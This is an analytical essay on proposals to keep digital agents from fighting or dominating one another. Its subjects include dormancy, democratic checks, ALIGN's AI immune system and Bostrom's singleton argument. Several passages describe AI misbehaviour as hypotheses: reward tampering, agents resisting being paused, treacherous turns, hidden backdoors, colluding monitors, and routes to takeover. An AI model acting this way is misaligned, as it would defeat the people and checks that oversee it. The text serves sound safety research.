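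Thrift is the weakest part of this structure. Yamakawa and Matsuo explain that restraint has not prevailed among living things because greedy rivals overwhelm thrifty groups. The same could happen among digital life forms if a single group broke the rule. Being digital makes restraint easier to practise, but it also lets a group that cheats multiply faster. A program that doubles every day becomes 1,024 programs in ten days, while its sleeping neighbours have not multiplied at all. Each copy needs a processor, which would slow the growth but also give the copies a reason to seize the sleeping programs' hardware. In the 2024 version, Yamakawa warns that if digital life forms multiplied exponentially, their competition for resources could devastate the world.

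### Survival as the common goal

Yamakawa and Matsuo doubt that a goal set by people would last, because a sufficiently intelligent AI could interfere with the source of that goal. In their example, an agent receives its reward by reading a number on a display through a camera. Instead of doing the work that raises the number, the agent could stick a piece of paper with a better number on the display. More generally, they expect sub-goals such as survival to displace an arbitrary goal over time. They accept that people may find a way to control more advanced AI, but saw no effective solution after a decade of discussion.

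The display example shows how an agent can cheat a measurement, but not that it would come to value survival above everything else. Yamakawa argued in 2019 that agents come to keep their local values stable, which would work against such a change. Nobody knows which tendency would be stronger in a superintelligent agent, so the claim that given goals would fade is plausible but unproven.

Yamakawa and Matsuo still wanted a shared goal, because without one each party would look after itself and the strong would take from the weak. They looked for a goal that as many forms of life as possible could share, including AIs and any extraterrestrials, and settled on the "survival of information".

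Their reasoning starts from physics, where everything tends toward disorder but two kinds of state are stable. One is a state of minimum energy, such as an atom in its ground state, and the other is a system that uses energy to keep repairing and copying itself. They take life to be the second kind, which has to preserve information, such as the information in genes, to keep its structure. Survival, as they define it, requires this information to be stored, withstand damage and be useful in the future. They admit that this does not prove that life has survival as a goal. They adopt the goal because they see no promising alternative, and because evolved creatures behave as though they had it, even though nobody gave them a goal. In the 2024 version, Yamakawa leaves out most of the argument and calls the common goal simply survival.

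If the goals that people set can drift, the shared goal might drift too. Yamakawa and Matsuo could reply that they expect drifting goals to end up at survival, so a shared goal of survival would not drift further. But this reply depends on whose survival the agents want. Instrumental convergence gives each agent a reason to preserve itself, its data and its hardware, but no particular reason to preserve other agents. Two people fighting over the last seat in a lifeboat are fighting because they both want to survive. Yamakawa and Matsuo themselves list the individual's drive to survive among the causes of struggle. For their common goal to bring peace, agents would have to care about the survival of information in general, including their rivals' information. Yamakawa and Matsuo say little about how self-preservation would turn into that.

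This is a serious gap, because the goal management system needs a common goal for judging disputes. An arbiter can compare how much two projects contribute to making a planet habitable, but would find it much harder to decide whether the survival of information favours keeping one agent's memories or another's. Each agent would also have a strong interest in the answer.

Yamakawa's later work does not settle the question. *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* lists a "risk of instability of purpose and value" among the problems to manage while superintelligence is emerging. *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"* (Yamakawa, 2025) hypothesizes that advanced AI may, under certain conditions, converge on benevolent values. Benevolence would add the concern for others that the goal of survival lacks, but nearly all the powerful agents would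 need to be benevolent, because a few that were not could exploit the rest.

The survival of information also guarantees people little, since Yamakawa and Matsuo would count the goal as achieved if information about humans and life on Earth lasted into the future, even if humans did not. They want a gentle transition and sketch one in three stages. At first people and digital life forms would coexist under property rights. Later a digital society would protect people while hiding its influence so well that many doubted it existed. In the end digital descendants would take over. Human interests would by then depend on "digital sapiences", agents that carry on human patterns of thought and culture, and these would survive only as long as they remained useful to the digital society. Yamakawa and Matsuo acknowledge that people may find this prospect uncomfortable. They also acknowledge that no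 one has identified the technology for a self-sustaining digital society, and that a life form able to reproduce entirely by itself might have to be as large as a chip factory.

### Would agents agree to sleep?

Dormancy is the most valuable idea in the two papers. An agent that loses a dispute but expects to wake up again loses much less than a soldier who dies, so it has less reason to fight to the end. The difficulty is that other agents decide whether it wakes up.

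An agent might be halfway through a long study of a glacier when its society asks it to sleep for a year to save power. It thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that anyone will wake it. If it cares only about the common goal and trusts the society's judgement that the power will do more good elsewhere, it should agree. If it has come to care about the study itself, the 30 per cent chance of never finishing gives it a reason to resist, even though its program would be safe. Pausing therefore works best among agents that already share a goal and trust one another. Among other agents, it makes conflicts less serious but doesn't remove their cause.

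A reader of the version that Yamakawa posted on the online forum LessWrong wrote that people could pause and store digital beings without harm, "beyond the harm of being coercively paused". A digital life form might well share the fear of never waking that Yamakawa attributed to people in hibernation, since the society he described in 2019 doesn't restart programs it has no use for. He has also suggested that a superintelligence might be too averse to risk because it would lack the human habit of assuming that things will carry on as normal. Such an agent might refuse to be paused even if the chance of never waking were very small.

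A mostly sleeping society could also overlook dangers. Hatamura describes organisations that draw sharp boundaries between jobs to prevent friction, until avoiding friction becomes the aim. Nobody is then responsible for some of the work, and accidents happen in those gaps. Similarly, a society that wakes agents only for needs it has recognised may not wake any to deal with a threat outside everyone's duties.

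Yamakawa and Matsuo would always keep some agents awake to manage the society's goals, carry on science and technology, and look after the data of the dormant agents, redesigning and reactivating them as needed. The agents that look after the data would have enormous power. They could defeat a rival without attacking it, by deciding that it was never needed and leaving it dormant, or by altering its program before waking it. An agent could try to protect itself by leaving copies in several places, or by agreeing to sleep only for a fixed term, but it would still need someone awake who was willing and able to enforce the agreement.

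## Designs for dividing power and for mutual monitoring

An agreement between agents is of little use unless somebody can enforce it, but anyone strong enough to enforce it may also be strong enough to abuse that power. Two Japanese designs try to avoid this problem. Doya and colleagues would divide power among several kinds of AI agents, much as democracies divide it among people. Yamakawa and his colleagues at ALIGN would have large numbers of AIs watch one another and quickly stop any that became dangerous.

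### Democratic devices

Doya and colleagues call humans "arguably the most dangerous species on this planet", but add that human societies have also developed ways to avoid catastrophe. In their view, giving one person or group too much power most often leads to misuse of resources, tyranny or war. Politics therefore has elections with term limits, separate branches of government and local governments. The economy has antitrust laws and the right to strike. Science has peer review, in which researchers look for flaws in prominent theories and new technologies.

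The AI version takes up only a few sentences of the article. Doya and colleagues want committees and peer review among different programs with overlapping abilities, as well as open-source code, agents that can explain their answers, and the eventual exclusion of any selfish agent.

These features support one another. If only one program can run the power grid, no other can take over when it is excluded. If three can, two can take over while a committee examines the third, using the explanations it provides. Open source also lets outsiders check a program, but this helps less with modern AI, because most of what a model has learned is stored in billions of numbers that are hard to interpret even when anyone can download them.

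Committees can't monitor everything, so Doya and colleagues also want agents to care about others. They cite brain studies in which people who favoured an equal division of rewards tended to have a larger and more active amygdala, an evolutionarily old part of the brain. People who maximised their own rewards had well-developed prefrontal cortices, which were active during selfish decisions. Doya and colleagues infer that brains evolved to care about others before they became good at planning, and they suggest building a similar concern into the core software of AI agents. The biology is only an analogy, and nobody knows how to install such concern reliably, but an agent that had it might behave well even when no committee was monitoring it.

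### What copying does to the human models

Each of these human devices depends on a person being a single individual who can't be in two places at once. Doya and colleagues mention cloned agents only when discussing how agents communicate, and they don't adapt the devices one by one. Some of the devices would work much better than others for agents that can be copied.

| Device | Why it works among people | What happens if agents can copy themselves |
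|---|---|---|
| Elections | Each person has one vote | An agent can gain votes by making copies |
| Term limits | The officeholder has to leave | A copy with the same values can take over, unless the limit covers all copies |
| Separation of powers | Different people run each branch | Copies of one program could run every branch |
| Local government | Residents run their own affairs | It still works where residents control the hardware |
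| Antitrust law | Regulators can restrain or break up a dominant firm | It still works if regulators measure computing power and ownership instead of counting agents |
| Right to strike | Employers can't easily replace all their workers | An owner can replace a striker with an obedient copy |
| Peer review | Reviewers make different mistakes | Copies make the same mistakes, so the reviewers must differ in design |
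| Exclusion | Others recognise the offender | The offender can return as a copy under a new name |

Designs that count individuals do worst. Those that depend on hardware do better, because chips are harder to multiply than programs. Peer review also works well if the reviewers are different enough. Suppose each reviewer misses one fault in ten. Three reviewers whose errors are independent will all miss a given fault once in a thousand cases, but three copies of one reviewer will still miss one in ten. Programs from different companies would probably fall in between, because they may have learned from much the same data.

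Open source makes this harder because anyone can copy an open program as well as inspect it. Copies of one good free program could fill most of the seats on every committee without any deliberate effort. Committees also need a way to handle dissent. In discussing science, Doya and colleagues ask what to do with a few studies that conflict with the majority, since they might be discoveries. Similarly, a committee gains little from including one unusual member if the others simply outvote it.

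Doya and colleagues want the committees to include people, who, unlike the other members, can't be copied. They argue that an organisation made up only of AI agents would perform badly, as human organisations do without diversity of opinion, and that human participation should be required except in simple, routine matters. They leave open how to guarantee human supervision as the number of AIs grows, and Yamakawa and his colleagues think people won't be able to keep up.

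### The AI immune system

In June 2025 Yamakawa published *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*, a one-sentence statement for people to sign. According to the statement, humanity's most promising route to a sustainable future is for diverse intelligences, including humans and AIs, to live in symbiosis and protect one another's well-being. Yamakawa proposed supporting activities that included using the most advanced AIs as an "immune system" for such a society. The next month, according to *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, he presented this immune system as one of four pillars. The others were an ethics that AIs form themselves, a treaty of mutual benefit between humans and AIs, and decentralised human groups that AIs would trust.

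A reader of the Manifesto objected that equal coexistence with a superintelligence would first require solving alignment or control. Another reader replied that the Manifesto implies more work on both, and that it also looks for ways to preserve some symbiosis if control fails. The reply is fair, but it means the immune system may have to work among agents that nobody has fully aligned, whereas Yamakawa's 2019 paper assumed that every agent acted in good faith.

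The immune system's main target is the agent chain reaction, in which interactions among AI agents set off a cascade that nobody foresaw. *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* summarises a talk by Kazuya Saginawa, the head of bitgrit, a company with a community of data scientists. Saginawa compared these chain reactions to a pandemic and stressed that the agent that starts one need not be malicious. It might break an ethical norm because it benefits from doing so, or pass on unverified information. For example, a delivery company's agent might cut costs by falsifying drivers' rest records. Rival companies' agents could then do the same to match its prices, and insurers' agents would set premiums using false records.

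People would often notice a cascade of errors too late to stop it from spreading. According to the ALIGN Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *Why We Need an AI Immune System Now*, a cascade can spread through 50 or more systems in tens of seconds, while people notice it after ten minutes and can act only after thirty minutes.

Saginawa described the remedy as three steps: detect the threat, isolate it and restore normal operation. The ALIGN Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *AI Immune System (AIS)* sets a target of 15 to 30 seconds for the whole response, which passes through up to four layers:

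- Edge sensors continuously watch each agent's behaviour and use of resources.
- Local guardians combine the sensors' signals, and can immediately isolate a process or limit its resources.
- Regional hubs handle threats that need wider judgement. Their monitoring nodes are supposed to reach a joint decision in one to three seconds, even if an attacker has compromised some of them.
- A global network combines threat patterns from around the world and updates the policies that the lower layers follow.

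In the delivery example, a sensor might detect that the rest records no longer match the vans' movements. A guardian would block the agent from filing more records, a hub would decide what to do about the rivals that had copied it, and the global network would send sensors elsewhere information on what to look for. Some responses would be faster, such as a reflex the speakers discussed at the July 2025 meeting, which would shut down an agent "within 10 seconds" if it consumed abnormal amounts of resources.

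The design also includes a way to trace the origin of an agent's code and every later change to it. This would help with exclusion, because a banned agent that returned under a new name would still have the same ancestry. It would also help with restoration, which the design otherwise barely covers, by showing which earlier version to go back to. An agent could still evade tracing by teaching its habits to a new program that shared none of its code.

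All of these response times are targets, and the roadmap runs to 2035. In 2026 and 2027 the system would only detect threats and make recommendations, and people would decide what to do, so it couldn't respond in 30 seconds to anything that needs a decision. From 2027 it would handle known threats automatically, and from 2032 it would run almost entirely by itself. By then it would also look for catastrophic actions that people carry out through AI.

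The first test covers only detection. Contestants in the Chapter's Detection Challenge search conversations between insurance-assessment agents for collusion. The early cases are open proposals to inflate a claim and share the proceeds, and later ones involve code words and odd timing. Contestants must also recognise cooperation that benefits everyone, including people, which the organisers class as benign. Success would show that software can spot some kinds of misconduct in written records, but the challenge doesn't test whether a network could stop an agent cleverer than its monitors.

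### Why AIs would do the monitoring

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville and one of the first to sign the Manifesto, argues that people will be unable to explain, predict, control or monitor sufficiently advanced AI. In February 2026 Yamakawa posted an essay in which he accepts these impossibility results and asks what changes if the monitor is another AI. He sorts Yampolskiy's arguments into three groups.

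About a third of the arguments depend on the limits of human thought. People react too slowly and can't follow what a very complex system is doing. Yamakawa thinks these arguments no longer apply if an AI does the monitoring, because it can work as fast as the agents it watches.

Other arguments against monitoring become weaker when AIs do it instead of people. An AI's inner workings may be opaque to people but partly readable to another AI. The gap in ability between a person and a superintelligence is fixed, but designers can improve an AI monitor. A network of AIs can still watch only a limited number of agents, but he expects that limit to be much higher than it is for people.

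The remaining limits apply to any monitor, and Yamakawa accepts them. Nobody can detect a new ability before it appears. Some systems are so complex that the only way to find out what they will do is to run them step by step. An agent may cooperate until it is strong enough to rebel, which Bostrom called a treacherous turn. Someone can also hide a backdoor, a secret trigger for bad behaviour, in a model so that no feasible test can tell the model from a clean one. Yamakawa replies that an AI monitor would at least notice the behaviour much sooner once it began.

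He therefore proposes relying less on prediction and more on detection, as the body does when it fights a virus it has never encountered. He would also replace the single monitor with a network in which each agent watches others and can be watched by them, so that no monitor would have to be cleverer than the agents it watched. He claims only that an imperfect defence gives a society a better chance than none.

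This is a reasonable argument for having AI monitors, but speed helps only if the first sign of trouble leaves time to act. An agent that waited until it could win outright might give no sign until it was too late. Yampolskiy had considered AI monitors and argued that they couldn't achieve accurate surveillance either, mainly because they couldn't predict new capabilities. He also warned that the monitoring software might become uncontrollable, and that the monitors and the agents they watch could enter an arms race. The ALIGN Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter answers that a network would be far harder to deceive than a single monitor, and that monitors should keep an advantage in resources, though this second condition assumes they can win the arms race.

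The essay was the first of four planned parts. It explains how an AI society might keep order, but does not address whether people would do well under it. The second part was to discuss what the survival of an AI society would mean for humanity, but by late April 2026 none of the later parts had appeared in Yamakawa's list of posts.

### Who defines a deviation

At the July 2025 meeting, according to *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, Saginawa asked how a society of AIs with diverse beliefs could judge what counts as a deviation. Yamakawa answered that people should separate disputes of fact from disputes of value. He expected disputes of fact to settle as evidence accumulated, but thought disputes of value would need higher-level rules that let different value systems coexist.

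Distinguishing facts from values is useful because monitors that disagree about a fact, such as whether a van driver rested on Tuesday, can look for more records. Records won't settle a disagreement about values, such as how much accident risk is acceptable in exchange for faster deliveries. Even for facts, evidence may take days to accumulate, and the immune system has 30 seconds. Someone also has to write the higher-level rules, which can't be neutral about everything because they have to specify which values the society won't tolerate.

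*Symbiotic Alignment via Collective Predictive Coding* (2026), a paper with contributors from ALIGN and several universities, gives a mathematical account of how such coexistence might look. Agents learn together and influence one another's beliefs, but the society can settle into several stable clusters of belief rather than one. In a monitoring network, these clusters may disagree about whether to cut off a particular agent, and the network still has to decide.

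An older Japanese approach extended human rules to machines. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence issued ethical guidelines in 2017. According to Doya and colleagues, the last article requires AI itself to follow them so that it can become a quasi-member of society. The ALIGN Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter thinks standards imposed by people will fail, because AIs can learn to recognise and exploit tests, and because people can't measure behaviour they don't understand.

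Its alternative is emergent machine ethics, the study of how AIs might form their own ethical norms by interacting with one another and with people. Yamakawa proposed a forerunner, "self-evolving machine ethics", in 2025. A workshop in Singapore in January 2026 covered both emergent machine ethics and more traditional work on specifying and verifying machine ethics. *Preface for The Machine Ethics Workshop* (Yamakawa, Slavkovik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the workshop accepted 11 of 23 submissions.

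The research programme has three parts. The first is a mathematical theory of when cooperative norms arise. The second is a system in which AIs, people and combinations of the two evaluate one another, which would give the immune system working criteria. The third is groundwork to make people more likely to find the resulting norms acceptable.

The theory draws on the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy, a way of behaving that a few individuals who behave differently can't displace. If nearly all agents report honestly and refuse to trade with liars, a lone liar loses business and honesty survives. But exaggeration can be stable too, because a lone honest agent may lose business when nearly all the others exaggerate. A stable norm therefore isn't necessarily a good one. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) similarly warns that emergent norms may be "inefficient, unstable, or unjust",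 depending on how the agents start out and how they respond to one another. If early conditions matter that much, the groundwork may be the part of the programme that matters most for people.

The Chapter predicts that emergent norms will last because all the agents, whatever else they want, have an interest in their own survival and in a stable society. Rules that protect those interests should give agents less reason to look for loopholes. This is plausible for agents that need one another, but an agent strong enough to survive alone has less reason to comply. A society can also be stable while treating outsiders badly, and people might be the outsiders. The Chapter acknowledges that there is no guarantee that humanity would find the norms acceptable.

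Another problem is that the immune system would enforce the norms that emergent machine ethics produced, and its data would then be used to test that theory. If monitors isolate agents that reject a norm, the agents that remain will appear to agree with it. To learn whether a norm had emerged on its own, researchers would need to observe what happened where nobody enforced it.

### False alarms and shared flaws

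Dangerous agents will probably be rare, so even accurate monitors could stop many more harmless agents than dangerous ones. Suppose a society has a million agents, of which 100 are dangerous. A monitor catches 99 per cent of the dangerous agents and wrongly flags one harmless agent in a thousand. It will flag 99 dangerous agents and about 1,000 harmless ones.

If a second monitor's errors were independent of the first's, and the network acted only when both flagged an agent, the network would stop 98 of the dangerous agents and about one harmless one. If the second monitor were a copy of the first, it would flag the same 1,000 harmless agents. Yamakawa argues that many monitors are hard to deceive, but he acknowledges that this also depends on their making different mistakes.

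Monitors with different designs can still make the same mistakes. One proposed technique detects departures from an established pattern of behaviour. An honest agent that invented a much better way to schedule deliveries would look unusual to every monitor, while a dangerous agent that changed its habits very slowly might look normal to all of them. Monitors could also lose their independence by talking to each other. At the July 2025 meeting, Hayashi described simulations in which language models with conflicting opinions tended to neutralise each other's views in conversation. Monitors should therefore record their own judgements before they confer.

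Shared flaws also threaten the regional hubs, which would use Byzantine fault tolerance, a type of procedure that lets a group of machines agree even when some of them send false messages. It normally works only if fewer than a third of the machines are faulty, so a hub with 1,000 machines could cope with 333 bad ones. If 600 of them ran the same model, an attacker who found one way to fool it could compromise all 600.

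The design makes allowance for mistakes. According to the ALIGN Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, the response would escalate with the severity of the threat, from dialogue to restriction, then isolation and finally human judgement. A short restriction does little harm to most agents, but it could do great harm if the agent controls a ventilator. Isolating an agent on which hundreds of others depend could start the kind of chain reaction the system is supposed to stop. The order of escalation is also a problem, because the most serious cases go to people, who are too slow by the Chapter's own account. The sensible reading is that the network would isolate the agent first and people would then decide whether to release it. Fast and reliable restoration would then matter as much as fast detection.

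### The power of the monitors

A network able to isolate any agent in the world within 30 seconds would be extremely powerful, and its designers also want it to keep more resources than the agents it monitors. Its purpose is to prevent one agent from dominating the rest, but if it succeeded, it could dominate them all and come close to being a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

Yamakawa's main answer is to have every monitor watched by other monitors, so that a single one that went bad would soon be found out. The ALIGN Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter also wants many countries to take part, with regional hubs in geographically and politically diverse places. It would encode international agreements in software that automatically flags violations. Participants in the first dialogue preferred many AIs with diverse values to one dominant superintelligence, and compared the many AIs to the "eight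 million gods" of Shinto.

These measures would protect the network from a rogue monitor, but they do much less to protect everyone else from the network. If the global layer adopted a bad policy, loyal monitors would enforce it, and the hubs' voting procedure would help them do so in unison. Monitors might also collude for their own benefit. A takeover could even happen without anyone planning it. *The Hermon Moment* (2026) describes how a lasting authority can emerge from the relations agents form with one another, and argues that alignment research therefore can't consider agents only one at a time.

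Hayashi and Takahashi's theoretical work suggests another reason for caution. They proved that the most intelligent agent possible in theory would maximise its "empowerment", roughly the range of actions open to it. At the second dialogue, Hayashi argued that such an agent would come to deviate from human instructions, and gave this as a reason to build an immune system. By the same argument, a monitor that approached this ideal would also come to deviate, and it would already have the authority to restrict others.

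Hayashi also suggested that where a physical shutdown was difficult, defenders might influence the beliefs of groups of AIs, much as election campaigns influence voters. He called this "cognitive warfare against AI". It might stop a dangerous group without damaging anything, but a network that used it could also shape the norms that others were supposed to judge it by.

The democratic devices would be useful here because the four layers divide the immune system by geographical reach, and the same chain of command runs through all of them. A separation of powers would divide it by function, so that one body set the criteria, another detected violations, a third imposed isolation and a fourth heard appeals. The bodies would have to use different models on hardware with different owners, since otherwise copies of one program could run all four. An antitrust rule could limit each owner's share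 of the monitors' computing power, even if the monitors together had more computing power than any agent they watched.

People could also keep a role that suits their slower pace. Monitors could isolate an agent at once, but the order would lapse after a day unless a panel that included people renewed it. This would satisfy Doya and colleagues, who want people to take part in all but routine matters, without delaying the response to an emergency. If the network isolated thousands of agents a day, however, the panel would need help reviewing the cases from AI agents that the network could not switch off.

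## The argument that one agent will end up in control

Committees and mutual monitoring work only while several powerful agents exist, and according to a well-known argument, eventually only one will. Bostrom's singleton hypothesis, set out in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), is that intelligent life from Earth will sooner or later form a singleton. He thought it more likely true than not. In a singleton, as he defined it, the agency at the top can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can control major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory.

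One of his reasons is the long trend toward larger political units, from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now to regional alliances and other international bodies. If this trend continues, it leads to a single order, but it could stop before then. Better surveillance and lie detection would help a central power, while cryptography might make centralised control harder.

Bostrom argued that a singleton might last forever once it had formed, because it could use its security technology to prevent challenges from within. A world of many powers has to survive every crisis to stay that way, and this asymmetry strengthens the hypothesis. If each decade brought a 5 per cent chance of a permanent singleton, one would have about a 92 per cent chance of forming within 500 years. But if the risk started at 5 per cent and halved every decade, the total would never reach 10 per cent.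 So a society of agents doesn't have to be perfectly safe from domination at the start, provided that it keeps getting safer.

Bostrom describes several ways for one agent or system to end up in control. It can get too far ahead for the others to catch up, it can outlast or absorb them, or the agents can agree to merge.

### Pulling ahead

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, explained how one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. He wrote the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as

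dI/dt = O / R

where I is the system's intelligence, O is the optimisation power, or skilled effort, that goes into improving it, and R is its recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement. At first nearly all the effort comes from people. Bostrom called the point at which the system contributes more than everyone else combined the crossover. After that, each improvement adds substantially to the effort behind the next one. If resistance stays constant, growth becomes exponential, and if resistance falls, growth is faster still. In one of his illustrations, a system that has been doubling in capacity every 18 months doubles again within 7.5 months of the crossover and grows a thousandfold within 17.9.

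This can turn a modest lead into a decisive one. Suppose an AI takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to become strongly superintelligent, and a rival project starts six months later. The leader finishes in month 12, but the rival doesn't reach the crossover until month 15. Six months is not an unusual gap. Bostrom looked at six technologies the superpowers competed over, including the atomic bomb and satellites, and found that the runner-up was between one month and five years behind.

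A leading AI might also be better than a human organisation at keeping its lead. Its parts need not have interests of their own, so it would have no unhappy employees for a competitor to hire or bribe. Competitors that fell too far behind might no longer understand the leader's discoveries well enough to copy them.

An agent that gains an advantage may not use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world. Bostrom thought an AI might show less restraint. People usually won't bet everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI that always wanted more resources might. Human conspirators also have to fear each other, which a single unified AI would not. If 60 people out of a hundred can seize power and exclude the other 40, then 35 of the 60 can later exclude the remaining 25. With a large enough lead, an AI might also be able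 to disarm everyone else without losing much. For these reasons an AI might not hold back, but whether it would want to dominate in the first place depends on its goals.

A society that had stayed multipolar for years could still lose its balance of power this way. Bostrom imagined two superintelligent powers, one only a few days ahead of the other. If research had become thousands of times faster, that lead might be enough for the leading power to develop and use a new weapon. Fear of retaliation would do little to stop it, because it could restore its losses from backups. Bostrom added that the effect would disappear if spying and copying sped up as much as research did.

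### Outlasting or absorbing the others

One group could take control without a single breakthrough if it kept growing at the expense of the rest. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses an argument by the researcher Carl Shulman that competition among emulations, which are digital copies of human minds, would favour "superorganisms", groups of copies whose members would willingly sacrifice themselves for the group. Human organisations stop growing partly because their members look after their own interests. A group without that problem could become much larger. A government could also staff its whole police force with copies of one loyal mind and replace each copy before its loyalty could weaken.

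The same process appears on a small scale in Yamakawa's thought experiment, since uniform teams do better there than others. He worried about fighting between the teams, but if one team kept winning, there would eventually be no other teams to fight. The winner could reach that point without destroying the others, by buying their hardware or outgrowing them until they no longer mattered. The main obstacle is that uniform teams cope badly with change, as Yamakawa himself noticed. Bostrom thought a group of copies could partly overcome this weakness by training its members in different skills.

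*Godlike Causal Eventuality* describes a simulation in which one agent can suddenly become far more capable than a competitor. Under steady competition, the stronger agent was 1.55 times as capable as the weaker one at a certain moment. When the stronger agent crossed a threshold that accelerated its growth, it was more than 19 million times as capable at the same moment. Random disturbances sometimes changed which agent won, but one always did. Even the runs without a threshold moved slowly toward a single survivor, so the simulation is better evidence of how quickly one agent can win than of whether rivals can coexist.

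### Merging by agreement

Agents might also create a singleton to avoid a war. If two of them are equally strong and fighting would destroy a third of everything they own, both would do better to divide it peacefully. Bostrom thought such agreements could create a singleton almost immediately after superintelligence arrived.

The parties would need to know that nobody was cheating. Even a perfect lie detector might not be enough, because a leader could order a secret weapons programme and then erase its memory of the order. The parties would also have to agree on how to divide the gains. An agent that could bind itself first, and prove it, might commit to accepting no less than 99 per cent. The others would then have to choose between 1 per cent and nothing, unless they had already bound themselves to refuse unfair offers. Bostrom expected such manoeuvres to affect the terms of an agreement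 more than its timing, though he accepted that talks could fail and lead to endless conflict.

If withdrawing from the treaty didn't deter cheats, the parties would need an enforcer stronger than any of them. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that an agency able to enforce treaties on rival states' vital security interests would in effect have to be a singleton. The US proposed something like this in 1946. Under its Baruch Plan, an international agency would have controlled nuclear technology, and no great power could have vetoed the punishment of violations. Stalin rejected the plan because the Soviet Union and its allies could easily be outvoted.

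### What the peacekeeping conditions would have to prevent

Takahashi's condition that no agent can dominate the rest is meant to guard against one agent becoming more powerful than the others. Taken literally, it would also forbid the treaty enforcer, which must be able to counter anything a signatory might do. The condition would therefore rule out some of the strongest forms of peace as well as conquest.

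The committees that Doya and colleagues propose are useful only if several kinds of programs stay independent, even when one outperforms the others and could absorb them by buying them out. Something would also have to stop the committee members from merging, openly or through collusion. The committees would help little against an agent that pulled ahead within weeks.

Yamakawa's monitors would have to notice that one agent was getting ahead while the others could still enforce a ruling against it. His arbiters would also have to stop successful teams from using each victory to gain a larger share of the resources. But his system already resembles a merger by agreement, so there is no reason for it to prevent one.

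### A worked example

Suppose a leader has 40 per cent of the world's useful resources, and its resources double every six months. Everyone else's double every year. After t years the leader's resources have grown by a factor of 4^t and the others' by 2^t, so the ratio between them is

(40 × 4^t) / (60 × 2^t) = (2/3) × 2^t

The leader has half the total when this ratio reaches 1, after about seven months. It has 90 per cent when the ratio reaches 9, after about three years and nine months.

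These results depend on growth rates staying steady, on the other agents not learning from the leader, and on nobody acting against it. Small changes to these conditions change the results greatly.

| Change to the example | Leader's share after four years |
|---|---|
| No change | 91% |
| The leader grows faster for only one year, then at the same rate as the others | 57% |
| Copying cuts the others' doubling time to eight months | 73% |
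| Copying lets the others grow as fast as the leader from the start | 40% |
| After six months, a coalition takes half of the leader's resources | 78% |

Confiscating half of the leader's resources (last row) sets it back by only about 19 months, because it still grows faster than everyone else. For a lasting result, a coalition would have to slow the leader's growth or share the leader's technology.

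An agent with 90 per cent of all resources might still lack a decisive strategic advantage, because it might be unable to stop the others from doing it terrible damage. A small share could be enough if it consisted of the resource that mattered most. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to readers of *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), suggested that if AI research suddenly became far more valuable, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could end up with 90 per cent.

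### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines a peaceful form of the same argument. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Countries that grow at the same constant rate keep the same relative size. But if AI can do nearly all work, a country can use its output to make more AI workers and robots, which produce still more output. Growth might then speed up as an economy gets larger, so the largest economy would grow fastest and its share would keep rising. (Forethought notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.)

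Trade changes the result because countries that trade freely grow together, as one large economy. Forethought uses the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's starting size and k is a constant. If a leader starts with 40 per cent of total output and the others trade as one bloc with 60, the leader's share falls to 14 per cent by the time the bloc has grown tenfold. If the others are instead three separate economies with 20 per cent each, the leader's share rises to 79 per cent by the time the leader has grown tenfold.

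A country would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The US produces about a quarter, but Forethought thinks an AI lead could plausibly take it past half, and the US and its allies together already produce more than half. Breaking off trade would be expensive, since no country can make advanced chips alone, but a country whose economy doubled every few weeks could soon make up the loss.

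Forethought thinks the most convincing objection is technological diffusion, the spread of inventions to others. It tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. A single company is less likely to manage this, though Forethought calls even that "strikingly plausible".

### Reasons the leader might not get away

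Ideas are hard to keep secret. According to Forethought, OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model in 2024 was enough to make similar systems much easier to build. Other countries can also take a robot apart to see how it works. And AI needs factories, raw materials and labour, most of which are outside any one country. If American AI tells German workers how to build better robots in German factories, Germany has the robots and much of the ability to make more.

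A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replied that leaks and spying would decline once AIs did the research, because no human would know the important secrets. He thought even a small nation could outgrow the rest if it had a sizeable head start and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. His argument about secrecy is good for research but weaker for products, which buyers can examine no matter who designed them. The leading country could refuse to sell its best products, but it would then lose the income from them.

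Trade also gives the leader a reason to leave others alone. If it is ten times better than they are at designing chips but only twice as good at growing food, it gains by designing chips and buying food. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* extends this argument to a world of many AIs, where any small player has an interest in preserving the rules that let it benefit from what others do. But a leader may not stay small. Once it could produce more with the others' land and hardware than it could get by trading with them, it would have a reason to take those resources.

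The economist Robin Hanson has long doubted that one project could suddenly leave everyone else behind. Grace quotes him as saying that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw choosing one reasonable overall design over another make a huge difference, and that getting many details right mattered more. If progress consists of many small improvements, no single team is likely to have most of them. Hanson's experience dates from before the mid-1990s. Since then one design, the transformer, has made a very large difference, which counts against his view of how much design matters. But Google researchers published it in 2017 and their competitors adopted it, so the example still supports his doubt that one team could keep such an advantage to itself.

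Christiano made a similar argument about size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to compete with the rest of the world. Even a thousandfold increase would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. By the same calculation, a company with a hundred billion dollars would need only a hundredfold increase, so the argument gets weaker as AI companies grow.

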